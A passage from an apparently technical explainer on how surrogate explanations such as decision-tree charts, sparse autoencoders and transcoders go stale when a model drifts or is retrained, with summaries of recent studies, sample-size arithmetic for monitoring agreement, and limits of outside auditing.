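These causes often occur together, because operators retrain f when its inputs drift. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) examines both causes on a public dataset of card transactions. Ozechi trained a fraud detector on the earliest 60% of the transactions and divided the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 each. The detector was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats a transaction as suspicious if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the others.

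Ozechi explained scores with ExIFFI, which follows a transaction through the forest's splits and gives a feature more credit when a split on it separates the transaction from many others. Ozechi then replaced the five top-ranked features with their median values from the training period and measured the relative change in the detector's score. A large change indicates that the detector was using those features. Replacing the top feature ranked by ExIFFI changed the score about 24 times as much as replacing a random one, and replacing the top 20 changed it about 12 times as much as replacing 20 random ones.

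The inputs clearly drifted. Depending on the window, 54% to 70% of the 376 features had a significantly different distribution from the training period. But Ozechi found no evidence of *concept drift*, a change in how the features relate to fraud. A separate classifier trained on the early data did not do significantly worse on later windows. Another classifier, which predicted the period a transaction came from, did no better when its inputs also included whether the transaction was fraudulent. This second test may not be very sensitive, since fewer than 5% of the transactions were fraudulent.

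For the unchanged detector, the effect of replacing the top five features fell by 9.1% between the first and last windows, from 0.0349 to 0.0317. Ozechi interprets this as a loss of fidelity, but later transactions may instead respond less to this intervention, whichever detector scores them. A detector trained only on the last window also showed a fall, of 5.6%, even though the windows were getting closer to its training data. The unchanged detector's attributions also became slightly more spread out, with the top five features' share falling from 18% to 17%, so replacing five features would probably have less effect even if the ranking were perfect.

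Ozechi's other comparison is more relevant to a stale surrogate. Ozechi tested the old detector's explanations on newer detectors, described as retrained on all the data up to each window. Replacing the five features that the old explanation ranked highest had 72% to 77% of the effect of replacing the top five from a fresh explanation, and about 14 to 16 times the effect of replacing random features. The gap between old and fresh explanations stayed roughly constant over the four windows. If the lender's chart behaved the same way after a retraining, it would still list factors that mattered, but it would leave out some that now mattered more.

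This is only an analogy, because ExIFFI takes its attributions directly from the detector, without a fitted surrogate. The study also covers only one dataset, one kind of detector and one attribution method. It does not show explanations failing while the detector still works well. The unchanged detector's F1 score, which penalises both missed fraud and false alarms, fell from 0.27 to 0.20, so an operator monitoring only detection would have known something was wrong.

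### One edited fact

A much smaller change to f can do more damage to a surrogate, but only on a few inputs. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited single facts in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. One edit made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. They made 20 edits, each to a separate copy of the model, and each edit changed the MLP weights in layers 3 to 10. They kept using a cross-layer transcoder trained on the original model and compared its attribution graphs before and after each edit.

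The replacement score (the share of influence on the answer that the graph traces back to the prompt) fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, including rephrased ones. Completeness, which gives credit for partly explained steps, fell by only about 0.06 on these prompts. Neither score changed much on prompts about other subjects with the same original answer, such as other things in Paris.

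A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input alone, so an edit to the MLP's weights can directly reduce the transcoder's accuracy. At the first edited layer, the input is unchanged, so the transcoder makes the same prediction as before, and the edit's whole effect on that layer's output goes into the error node. The local replacement model still answers "Rome" because the error nodes are added back, so comparing its answer with the edited model's would not reveal the problem.

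The damage would also barely show in an average over ordinary text. If one prompt in 10,000 is about the location of the Eiffel Tower, a fall of 0.3 on those prompts lowers the average replacement score by 0.00003. Even at one prompt in 100, the average would fall by only 0.003. To find the problem, an operator has to test prompts about whatever changed, which is difficult if a supplier has not announced the change.

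Friedman and Song also tried to repair the transcoder by training it further on the edited model's activations on Wikipedia text. They stopped when the loss on general text, with the transcoder in place, reached its pre-edit level. All 20 runs met this target at the first check, after 100 training steps, because the edit had hardly affected the loss on general text. The replacement score on the edited facts recovered very little. This is a weak test of refitting, since longer training on relevant prompts might have worked. But it shows that an analyst who uses average performance to decide when to stop refitting can stop before the transcoder is repaired on the edited facts.

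The damage grew when Friedman and Song edited more facts in the same model. On edited prompts, the replacement score was 0.47 after one edit, 0.36 after ten, and about 0.35 after 1,000. Completeness fell only from 0.85 to 0.82 over that range, while the number of active features per token rose almost sevenfold. With 50 or more edits, further training ran for much longer and changed the transcoder substantially. When they applied the retrained transcoder to the original model, its features' activations no longer closely resembled those of the old features, so researchers' labels for the old features might be wrong for the new ones.

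The stale transcoder could still show a researcher roughly what the edit had changed. In the Eiffel Tower example, a feature that responds to text about the Louvre dropped out of the graph, and features for Italy, ancient Rome and the papacy appeared. However, much of the path from the prompt to "Rome" ran through error nodes.

### The staleness penalty

Changes in a model's weights affect sparse autoencoders less directly, because they reconstruct a layer's activations, not the computation that produces them. An autoencoder goes out of date if the activations move away from the directions it learned. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) derive how much this degrades a simplified autoencoder in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*.

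Start with the case of one direction. Suppose all of a model's activations, measured from their average, lie along a single line, and a dictionary with one feature has learned that line. Further training then turns the activations by an angle θ. An activation of length a now has a component of only $a\cos\theta$ along the dictionary's direction, so the part of its squared length that the dictionary misses is

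$$a^2-a^2\cos^2\theta=a^2\sin^2\theta$$

The dictionary loses 0.8% of the variance at 5 degrees, 3% at 10 degrees, about 12% at 20 degrees and 41% at 40 degrees. Doubling a small angle roughly quadruples the loss, so an autoencoder can show little damage after several small updates and then get worse quickly if the updates keep turning the activations the same way.

Real activations vary in many directions. Let Σ be their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. The simplified autoencoder keeps k directions and discards the rest. If P is the projection onto the directions that it keeps, its average squared error is the variance in the directions that it discards:

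$$L(P;\Sigma)=\mathrm{tr}\bigl[(I-P)\Sigma\bigr]$$

The best choice of P keeps the k directions with the most variance. Let $P_0$ be the best choice for the original model, and let $\Sigma_t$ and $P_t$ be the covariance and the best choice after t updates. The *staleness penalty* is the extra error from keeping the old dictionary instead of adapting it:

$$S_t=L(P_0;\Sigma_t)-L(P_t;\Sigma_t)=\mathrm{tr}\bigl[(P_t-P_0)\Sigma_t\bigr]$$

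The penalty can't be negative, because no choice has a lower error on the current activations than $P_t$. Gupte and colleagues prove that

$$(\lambda_k-\lambda_{k+1})\sum_i\sin^2\theta_i\;\le\;S_t\;\le\;(\lambda_1-\lambda_d)\sum_i\sin^2\theta_i$$

Here the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the old and new sets of directions, and $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are the current variances along the d main directions, from largest to smallest. With two dimensions and one feature, the two bounds are equal and the penalty is exactly $(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\sin^2\theta$. If the variances are 4 and 1, a turn of 20 degrees gives a penalty of 0.35, or 7% of the total variance of 5. If the variance in the second direction is zero, the same turn gives a penalty of 12%, as in the one-direction case.

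Under this formula, only rotation makes a dictionary stale. If the activations become more variable but their main directions stay the same, the old dictionary's error may rise, but it is still the best dictionary of its size. An operator therefore can't tell from a larger reconstruction error alone whether the surrogate is stale or the model has become harder to describe. She would also have to refit the surrogate and compare the two errors.

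A real sparse autoencoder is not a projection, so the formula explains how staleness can arise but doesn't predict how large it will be.

### Refitting can restore the fit without restoring the features

Gupte and colleagues tested real autoencoders on two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, under what they call self-consuming training. They trained each generation of a model on about five million tokens of text generated by the previous one, and trained a control on the same amount of real text. After five generations, the self-consuming model's perplexity on real text (a measure of how poorly it predicts that text) was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

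Each autoencoder was tested both frozen as it was before the first generation and refitted to the current generation. For Pythia, the frozen autoencoders got steadily worse on the self-trained models relative to the controls, explaining less variance and needing more features. This happened with three dictionary sizes and three designs, and the decline was greatest with the largest dictionary. For Gemma, the decline was slight at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19. For both models, refitting removed most of the difference in variance explained.

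These results are differences from a control that was also changing. If D is the difference in error between the self-trained model and its control, then in the simplified setting

$$D_{\text{frozen}}-D_{\text{refitted}}=S_{\text{self-trained}}-S_{\text{control}}$$

The comparison isolates the extra staleness from training on synthetic text but leaves out any staleness that both versions share. Most operators train at least partly on real data, so they would want to know how large the control's penalty was.

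Refitting did not fully restore Pythia's features. Gupte and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the autoencoder's features for 35 tasks, such as recognising a text's language or a person's profession. Probes that used all the features worked about as well on the self-trained models as on the controls. Probes limited to the best one, two or five features did worse on the self-trained models, and refitting the autoencoder did not fix this. The information was still present, but it was spread over more features, which makes each feature harder for a person to label and use.

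The simplified autoencoder shows how this can happen. Suppose feature $z_1$ indicates whether a text is in French and $z_2$ indicates something unrelated. A refitted dictionary might instead contain

$$z_1'=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2'=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

Both dictionaries give the same reconstruction, and a probe with access to both new features can recover the French signal exactly as $(z_1'-z_2')/\sqrt2$, but neither feature indicates French by itself. Because the reconstruction error is the same, refitting to minimise it does not prevent this kind of mixing. Sparsity penalties discourage some mixing in real autoencoders, but they evidently did not prevent all of it in Pythia.

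Gemma showed no lasting loss of this kind. Its clearest damage on probes was at layer 12, and refitting repaired much of it. Deleting features and measuring the effect gave mixed results for both models. Gemma may have fared better partly because its training used smaller steps and so changed the model less. Gupte and colleagues ran each sequence of generations only once, so some of the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

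### Surrogates that survive further training

Training a model on its own output for five generations is an unusually harsh test. More commonly, developers train a *base model*, which only continues text, to follow instructions as a chat model. Several groups have found that autoencoders trained on the base model still work well after this change. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, reports that those trained on the base model raised the chat model's loss almost as little as those trained on the chat model. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested one autoencoder on both versions of the 2B model and found that it added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's.

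These two numbers are close, but both are large. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, each means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 2.4. The autoencoder transferred in the sense that it was about equally faithful to both models. The test text also came from ordinary web pages, where a chat model may behave much like its base model.

Averages can again hide a problem with the behaviour the user cares about most. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base autoencoders for Gemma with versions trained further on chat data. The two kinds had similar effects on the loss, but they differed in how well they reconstructed the direction in the activations associated with refusing harmful requests. The cosine similarity was 0.98 for the chat versions and 0.86 for the base versions, which the paper calls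 slightly lower. By the sine-squared rule, the base versions miss about 26% of that direction's squared length, compared with 4% for the chat versions. Someone using a base autoencoder to study refusals would have good reason to refit it.

Developers also commonly update models with reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for good answers. In *SAEPO*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a frozen autoencoder to help decide which tokens to reward while training a small Qwen model on mathematics and code. Afterwards they ran the same text through the original and trained models. Of the 1,000 features that were active most often in the original, 94.3% to 97.1% were still in the top 1,000 in the trained model. The average cosine similarity between activations and the autoencoder's reconstructions fell from 0.957 to 0.932–0.940 on mathematics, and from 0.952 to 0.945–0.949 on code.

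This is good evidence that the common features survived. It is weaker evidence about rare ones, because the test covered only the most active 1.5% of the autoencoder's 65,536 features. The fall in cosine similarity is larger than it looks. A similarity of 0.957 leaves about 8% of an activation's squared length outside the direction of its reconstruction, and 0.932 leaves about 13%, so the unexplained part grew by more than half in the worst case. The training also penalised the model for moving away from its starting point, which probably helped keep its features stable.

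*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found more change. It measured the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features active in both the original and trained models divided by the number active in either. The overlap fell smoothly from 1 to 0.716 during training. This autoencoder has 32 features active at once, so an overlap of 0.716 means that about 27 were the same in both models. The 94.3% from Zhao and colleagues would be 0.89 on this scale, so the two results are closer than a direct comparison of 94.3% with 0.716 would suggest, and the two studies also count features differently. The variance that the autoencoder left unexplained rose only from 52.1% to 53.9%, so an operator who monitored reconstruction alone would have seen little sign that the active features were changing.

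Several kinds of update seem to affect late layers most. In the same reinforcement learning study, the largest change in any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 but 0.060 at layer 27. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested autoencoders on Dream, a language model that writes by filling in masked words. Autoencoders trained on the base model worked almost as well on the instruction-trained version as new ones did, at every layer tested except the deepest. These results and the Gemma results from Gupte and colleagues suggest that an operator with limited time should check surrogates of late layers first.

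Some researchers rely on frozen autoencoders remaining usable after the model changes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained one with 2.1 million features on the base model of GPT-4o and applied it to further-trained versions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses frozen autoencoders to measure changes in a model, because any change in their output must come from the model. However, the old labels may no longer describe what the features respond to.

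A frozen autoencoder also has no feature for anything the model learned later. *Gemma Scope* suggests that fine-tuning mostly strengthens or weakens existing features and adds some new ones specific to chat, which have little effect on predicting the next token. If so, the new features would appear only as unexplained variance. A researcher could see that the autoencoder was missing something, but would need to refit it to find out what.

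## Detecting divergence in a running system

When a surrogate stops matching f, nothing in the lender's systems breaks, so somebody has to check for the mismatch. This is easier than monitoring f's accuracy, which can require waiting two years to learn whether a borrower repays. A fidelity check needs only f's output, so the lender can compare the chart with f on the day applications arrive. Even so, Ozechi observes that organisations rarely monitor explanations as carefully as they monitor performance, including in regulated fields that require explanations.

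### A monitoring routine

The lender's routine could have five parts:

1. Replay a fixed reference set before every release. The analyst keeps a few thousand past applications, including some for each leaf of the chart and some near f's cut-off, and runs both models on them. She never uses these applications to fit the chart, since that would make agreement look better than it is.
2. Compare the two models on a random sample of live applications. The reference set can't show that the mix of applicants has changed.
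3. Take extra samples from groups that matter, such as refused or self-employed applicants, and from whatever the last update touched.
4. Test the reasons by removing inputs.
5. Decide in advance how much disagreement raises an alarm and who must respond, for instance by keeping the chart out of refusal letters until someone finds the cause.

The chart takes almost no computation to run, so the lender could compare the models on every live application instead of a sample. Sampling matters more when g is large or a supplier charges for each query to f.

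To sample the inputs an update affected, the analyst has to know which they were, and the supplier may not tell her. To help find them, she can store f's outputs on the reference set and compare them with today's. If f is deterministic, any difference means that f has changed. She can then take extra samples from the kinds of applicant whose scores moved most. A language model's answers may vary between runs, so she would have to compare probabilities and allow for the usual variation. Targeted samples matter because some changes barely affect an average, as with Friedman and Song's edited facts.

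In a removal test for the chart, software could take each of several hundred refused applicants, substitute typical values for the inputs that the chart gives as reasons, and record how far f's score moves. It would then do the same with the inputs that a fresh explanation of the current f ranks highest. The ratio of the two effects is better to track than the first effect alone, because the first effect shrank over time in Ozechi's fraud study even for a detector trained on the latest data.

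### How many checks are enough

Factories have a similar problem when they inspect products for defects. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a formula that also works here if each disagreement between f and g counts as a defect. Let $p_0$ be the usual rate of disagreement and $p_1$ the higher rate that the operator wants to catch. The number of checks she needs is

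$$N \ge \left(\frac{a\,s_0+b\,s_1}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the values of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ at the two rates. The number $a$ depends on how often she will tolerate an alarm when nothing has changed, and $b$ on how often she will tolerate missing a real change. Both are quantiles of the standard normal distribution. For 5% false alarms and a 90% chance of catching the change, $a$ is 1.645 and $b$ is 1.282.

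Suppose agreement between the chart and f falls from 95% to 90% for all kinds of applicant. Disagreement rises from 5% to 10%, and the formula gives

$$\left(\frac{1.645\times0.218+1.282\times0.300}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 221$$

Suppose instead that agreement falls from 95% to 45%, but only for the 2% of applicants who already have a loan with the lender. Overall agreement is then 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 45% = 94%. The analyst now has to detect a drop of one percentage point instead of five, which takes about 4,400 random checks. If she samples only applicants with an existing loan, twelve checks are enough.

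| Change | Where she samples | Checks | Disagreements expected if nothing has changed | Alarm at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 90% for everyone | All applicants | 221 | 11 | 17 |
| 95% to 45% for 2% of applicants | All applicants | about 4,400 | 220 | 244 |
| 95% to 45% for 2% of applicants | Those 2% | 12 | 0.6 | 3 |

The formula relies on an approximation that fails for very small samples. By NIST's rule of thumb, the approximation needs at least 100 checks when the usual disagreement rate is 5%. For the last row, the analyst has to add up the exact binomial probabilities instead. With twelve checks, the probability of three or more disagreements is 2.0% if nothing has changed and 99.2% if agreement has fallen to 45%. Twelve checks are more than necessary, since six checks with an alarm at two disagreements would just meet the original targets.

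At 200 applications a day, the lender would need about three weeks to collect 4,400, even if it checked every one. Four applicants a day would have existing loans, so collecting twelve would take three days. The analyst can run both tests on the same data by checking every application and then breaking the results down by group, though she can only do this for groups she has thought of.

These numbers apply only if the analyst knows the usual 95% exactly. If she estimated it from a sample no larger than the new one, she would need roughly twice as many checks. NIST also suggests a small correction, which raises 221 to 241.

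### Clean results and repeated tests

Sometimes a batch of checks turns up no disagreement at all. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of n clean checks in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean checks, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*, a column for quality engineers, gives the example of 300 tests without a failure, which put the failure rate below 1%. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, arrive at the same relationship for audits of machine learning models. To notice a property that appears in a share ε of random queries, with a chance δ of missing it, an auditor needs on the order of $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ queries.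 With δ at 5%, this is 3/ε.

An eight-leaf chart will rarely go 300 applications without a disagreement, so the rule is more useful for errors that should never happen. For example, the lender might decide that the chart must never approve anyone to whom f gives more than a 30% chance of default, and count only those cases. A small clean sample establishes little. Twelve clean checks are good evidence that agreement hasn't collapsed to 45%, but are still compatible with disagreement of up to 22%. The bound also covers only the population from which the analyst drew her sample at random, so a clean run on the reference set gives no bound for live applicants.

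A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every week for a year, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 52 weekly tests, each would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, and the number of checks needed to catch a fall in agreement from 95% to 90% would rise from 221 to about 450.

The same arithmetic applies to groups. If the analyst tests twenty groups with twelve checks each and sets the alarm at three disagreements, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 33%. Raising the alarm level to four disagreements corrects for the number of tests and reduces that chance to 4.4%. Because a fall in agreement to 45% is so large, she would still catch it in any one group 96% of the time.

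Dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests can be too strict when an operator runs hundreds of them. Ozechi used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which the i-th value is at most 5% × i/m. The i tests with the smallest p-values then count as alarms. An operator who has time to investigate a few false alarms may prefer this procedure.

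### Finding the cause

After an alarm, the analyst needs to know which part of the system changed. She can quickly check two possibilities using the reference set. If the chart's answers differ from the ones she stored, the chart has changed. If f's probabilities are unchanged but the decisions differ, someone has moved the cut-off.

That leaves f and the mix of applicants. To separate them, she can measure the chart's agreement with the old and new versions of f on both old and new applications. Suppose she gets these figures:

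| | Old applications | New applications |
|---|---|---|
| Old f | 95% | 94% |
| New f | 91% | 88% |

Agreement has fallen by seven points in total. On old applications, replacing f lowers it by four points. With the old f, the new mix of applicants lowers it by one. Those two effects would bring agreement down to 90%, but it is 88%, so the other two points come from the combination. If $A$ is agreement, with the version of f written first and the applications second, this last part is

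$$A_{\text{new,new}}-A_{\text{new,old}}-A_{\text{old,new}}+A_{\text{old,old}}=88-91-94+95=-2$$

A combined effect like this arises when the new f differs from the chart mostly on the kind of applicant that has become more common. For example, the share of self-employed applicants might have risen from 10% to 30%. The figures in the table would follow if the chart's agreement with f had fallen from 95.5% for the old f to 92.5% for the new one among salaried applicants, and from 90.5% to 77.5% among self-employed applicants.

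It is best to report the two points separately, because their attribution depends on the order in which the analyst makes the changes. If she changed f first and the applications second, she would attribute four points to f and three to the applicants. If she changed the applications first, she would attribute six to f and one to the applicants. Neither answer is wrong, but two people who used different orders could argue pointlessly.

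The combined effect is also the noisiest of the three because it depends on all four measurements. With 2,000 independent applications per measurement, its standard error is about 1.2 points, so an estimate of two points could easily be due to chance. Running both versions of f on the same applications should cancel some of this noise.

The method requires the old f. If the supplier has withdrawn it, the analyst can't measure its agreement with the surrogate on new applications. She could still learn that the new f lowers agreement by four points on old applications, but not how much of the other three-point drop comes from the new applicants alone and how much from their combination with the new f.

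### Watching attributions for change

Operators can also monitor the attributions themselves. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) defines explanation shift as a difference between how f's predictions are explained on its training data and on new data. The paper's detector computes attributions for f's predictions on held-out data from the original period and on the new data, labels each set of attributions "old" or "new", and trains a second classifier to tell the two apart. It then measures how well the classifier ranks new cases above old ones (the AUC), and reports no shift if the AUC is about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

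Attributions can be more informative than inputs because they aren't affected by changes that don't matter to f. If the lender records each applicant's brand of phone but f doesn't use it, a change in which brands are popular alters the inputs but not the attributions. Attributions can also reveal changes that don't show up in the outputs. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two inputs, $f(x)=x_1+x_2$. In the old data $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. The sums have the same distribution, but most of each sum now comes from $x_1$ instead of $x_2$.

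In the 2023 preprint of the same paper, Mougan and colleagues tested a subtler change. They trained a model on two unrelated inputs whose product determined the outcome, then drew new data in which the inputs had a correlation of 0.2. Each input alone looked the same as before, and standard tests on 50,000 samples found no significant difference, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. The same tests on the attributions gave p-values below $10^{-147}$. A lender would face this kind of change if high debts and new jobs stayed as common as before but occurred more often in the same people.

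They also trained a model on Californian data from 2014 to predict who commutes for more than 20 minutes, and applied it to data from 2018. The detector found the smallest shift in California itself and the largest in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference.

Mougan and colleagues point out that the method cannot detect concept drift, because that requires the true outcomes. Explanation shift also does not measure a surrogate's fidelity. In the example with the swapped ranges, a surrogate that also added the two inputs would match f perfectly before and after the change, but the detector would still raise an alarm. The detector can also miss a loss of fidelity, which is more dangerous. If an operator computes the attributions from g instead of f, and the supplier replaces f while the applicants stay the same, the attributions will not change.

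Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, monitored a surrogate directly. They added noise or other distortions to the inputs of tree-based models, without retraining the models, and compared SHAP and surrogate explanations before and after. In one test on consumer spending data, the noise had almost no effect on a random forest's performance, and its top five features by SHAP kept the same order. But when they refitted a decision tree surrogate to the forest's outputs on the noisy data, only two of the tree's top five features were the same as before. They conclude that a global surrogate can reveal drift that SHAP misses.

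That may be true, but the result is hard to use as an alarm. Trees can change a lot when an analyst refits them to a new sample from the same population, so she would first have to measure how much they vary without drift. Zafar and colleagues' full system raises an alert if any one of several signals crosses its threshold. All 22 of their test conditions involved drift and all produced an alert, so the false alarm rate is unknown. They acknowledge the risk of alert fatigue and call for tests without drift. Comparing the old tree with the new one also doesn't show whether the old tree still agrees with f, which the operator can check by running the old tree and f on the new data.

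Stable attributions don't guarantee good decisions either. The researchers distorted age and race in data on reoffending. Among people in the protected group who did not reoffend, the share the model wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend rose from 38% to 70%. Age was not among SHAP's top five features before or after the distortion. SHAP may have described the model correctly throughout, since the model had not changed, but an auditor who relied on the top five features would have had no warning.

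### Screening a cheap model that explains a costly one

Querying a large language model can cost too much for an operator to use LIME. LIME may need 1,000 queries for one explanation, and *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that explaining 50 examples from GPT-4o would cost more than $100. The paper's proposed approach, called screen-and-apply, builds the explanation from a cheap model's outputs instead, provided that the cheap model passes two tests.

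An operator runs the main test once for each task. She picks an input on which the two models give the same answer and fits one LIME explanation to the costly model's outputs and another to the cheap model's. She then measures how accurately each explanation predicts the *costly* model's answers on altered copies of the input. If $q_{\text{costly}}$ and $q_{\text{cheap}}$ are the two accuracies, she computes

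$$d = q_{\text{cheap}}-0.9\,q_{\text{costly}}$$

For instance, if the original model's explanation is 90% accurate and the surrogate's is 84% accurate, d is 84 − 81 = 3 points. The evaluator repeats this on more inputs and, after each one, calculates a 95% confidence interval for the average d. The surrogate passes if the whole interval is above zero and fails if the whole interval is below zero. It also fails if the result is still unclear after 50 inputs.

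The other test compares the two models' answers on every input in normal use. If the answers match, the operator uses the surrogate's explanation. Otherwise, she generates one from the original model, which takes more compute.

Liu and colleagues tried this with twelve models on sentiment analysis, multiple-choice questions and short-answer questions, using LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that also fits a linear surrogate. On average, 98.9% of the passes were correct, in that the cheap model's explanations reached 90% of the costly ones' accuracy. The test was more likely to reject a model that met this threshold than to accept one that didn't. With LIME, it passed only 76% to 80% of the cheap models that met the threshold, and with Kernel SHAP, 96% to 97%. These wrong rejections matter less than they might, because an operator can try several cheap models.

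Checking whether the two models agree on individual inputs also proved useful. On high school chemistry questions, LIME explanations from the small model Qwen 2.5 7B predicted 59% of GPT-4o's answers overall, and 73% on the questions where both models chose the same answer. GPT-4o's own explanations predicted 80% over all the questions.

Liu and colleagues report an average saving of 90.5% for GPT-4o. This figure seems to count models that run on the operator's own hardware as free. If the operator pays for access to the best cheap model, the paper's cost ratios imply an average saving of about 87%. The saving was smallest for multiple-choice questions, at 79%, presumably because the models disagreed more often and GPT-4o had to explain more of its own answers.

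The surrogate's explanations were good enough for some practical purposes. Liu and colleagues used them to choose which examples to delete from long prompts while keeping at least 90% of GPT-4o's performance. This allowed 91% as much compression as using GPT-4o's own explanations. In another experiment, they added misleading examples to the prompts until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%. On sentiment analysis, deleting the examples flagged by the surrogate's explanations brought accuracy back to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% for GPT-4o's own explanations and 87.1% for random deletion.

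An explanation can pass the test without being accurate in absolute terms. The standard is 90% of the accuracy of the costly model's own explanation, so if that explanation is only 80% accurate, a cheap one can pass at 72%. The procedure also recalculates the interval after every input, with no stated correction, so an explanation has up to 50 chances to pass by luck. The high share of correct passes suggests that this did little harm in these experiments, but it might matter more with cheap models close to the 90% line. Both tests compare outputs, and the Meta study of open and closed language models found that two models can give the same answer while depending on different sentences.

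An operator should also not treat the result of the main test as permanent. A company that sells access to a model may update it, and the result would then apply to a model that no longer exists. The check on individual inputs provides some warning of this without extra testing, since the model and its surrogate would probably start to disagree more often.

### What outsiders can check

An operator can run f on any input, but applicants, journalists and campaign groups usually cannot, and may have only the decisions and explanations that people have received.

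Explanations can still greatly help an outsider if the provider is honest. Yadav and colleagues consider an auditor who wants to know whether f responds to a particular input, such as a postcode. Without explanations, she would query many pairs of applications that differ only in postcode, and the 3/ε rule above would apply. If she knows that f is linear and receives a truthful counterfactual, meaning the nearest application that would get the other decision, one query is enough. The difference between the two applications is proportional to f's weights, so if the postcode differs, f uses it. Other explanations help less. In the worst case, anchors give the auditor no information beyond the decisions themselves, although they considerably reduced the number of queries on real datasets. If f is a decision tree and the provider reveals the path behind each decision, she may need as many queries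 as the tree has nodes.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, drop the assumption of honesty. Their auditor receives n randomly drawn people, f's decision on each, and an explanation for each. An explanation consists of a region $R_x$ around the person x and a simple model $g_x$ that should match f inside it. The auditor cannot query f at points of her own choosing. The error of one explanation is the share of people in its region for whom it gives the wrong decision:

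$$L(x)=\Pr_{x'}\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\bigr]$$

She picks a limit γ, such as 20%, and tries to estimate the share of explanations whose error is at least γ.

The difficulty depends mainly on the *locality* λ, the share of the population inside the smallest region. To check an explanation, the auditor needs other people from its region, and she can expect only about nλ of them in a sample of n people. If a region covers one applicant in 10,000, she would need 120,000 applicants to find twelve.

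Pooling results from many regions, each with one or two people in it, may not solve this problem, because very different sets of explanations can produce the same pooled results. For example, every explanation might be wrong for 20% of its region, or half of them might be wrong for 40% and the other half perfect. With one extra person per region, the auditor sees a 20% error rate in both cases, but if γ is 30%, the share of bad explanations is zero in the first and 50% in the second. Two people per region would start to separate these cases, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct harder ones that look identical until a region contains on the order of 1/ε people, where ε is the auditor's tolerance for error.

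From this they prove that for any auditing method there is some model and explainer on which the method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time, unless n exceeds roughly

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-c\varepsilon}}$$

for a constant c. In other words, the number of people grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. The proof assumes very small regions, below one person in 10,000 if the tolerance is one percentage point, and at least one input that varies continuously.

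They also give a method that works when n is about

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the tolerance on the limit γ, as a fraction of it, and $\varepsilon_2$ is the tolerance on the final estimate. With γ at 20%, $\varepsilon_1$ at 10% and $\varepsilon_2$ at 5%, a region that covers a tenth of the population calls for about 25,000 people. A region that covers one person in 10,000 calls for about 25 million.

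The region an explanation covers can be very small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study an artificial population spread over three nested spheres in d dimensions, where f gives people on the middle sphere a different decision from the rest. They show that a linear explanation for someone on the outer sphere, which applies within a ball around that person, either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. That limit is about one person in 20,000 with ten inputs, and less than one in $10^{28}$ with 60 inputs, the number the lender uses.

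The lender's customer data isn't distributed on a sphere, and real inputs are often correlated, which reduces the effective number of dimensions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that anchors can be auditable on tabular data with few inputs, because the method looks for rules that cover many people. They expect the problem to be worst for images, where an explanation may hold for little beyond the one image. Their framework also leaves out SHAP, which doesn't define a region.

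Even a successful audit of this kind shows only that explanations match f's decisions inside their regions. A provider can produce explanations that pass an auditor's checks and still mislead people elsewhere. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call such a match necessary but not sufficient for trust, and they see a third-party auditor with more access to the model as the only way forward. An auditor who could query f freely would not have to wait for people to turn up in a region, because she could generate as many test applications inside it as she needed.

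## Keeping two models synchronised, and the case for having only one

Suppose the lender starts using a newly trained f on Monday morning and its analyst refits the chart on Wednesday afternoon. Until then, staff explain the new model's refusals with a chart of the old one. If the lender gets 200 applications a day and f refuses a tenth of them, this affects about 50 people. The lender can avoid the gap by releasing f and the chart together, but then it has to refit and recheck the chart at every update. Some researchers think the lender would do better with only one model.

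### Releasing both models together

If the lender controls f, it can keep a new version out of service until the chart is ready:

1. Freeze the candidate. The analyst fixes the exact version of f, the software that prepares its inputs and the cut-off, and gives the combination a single identifier.
2. Refit the chart to that combination and give the chart the same identifier.
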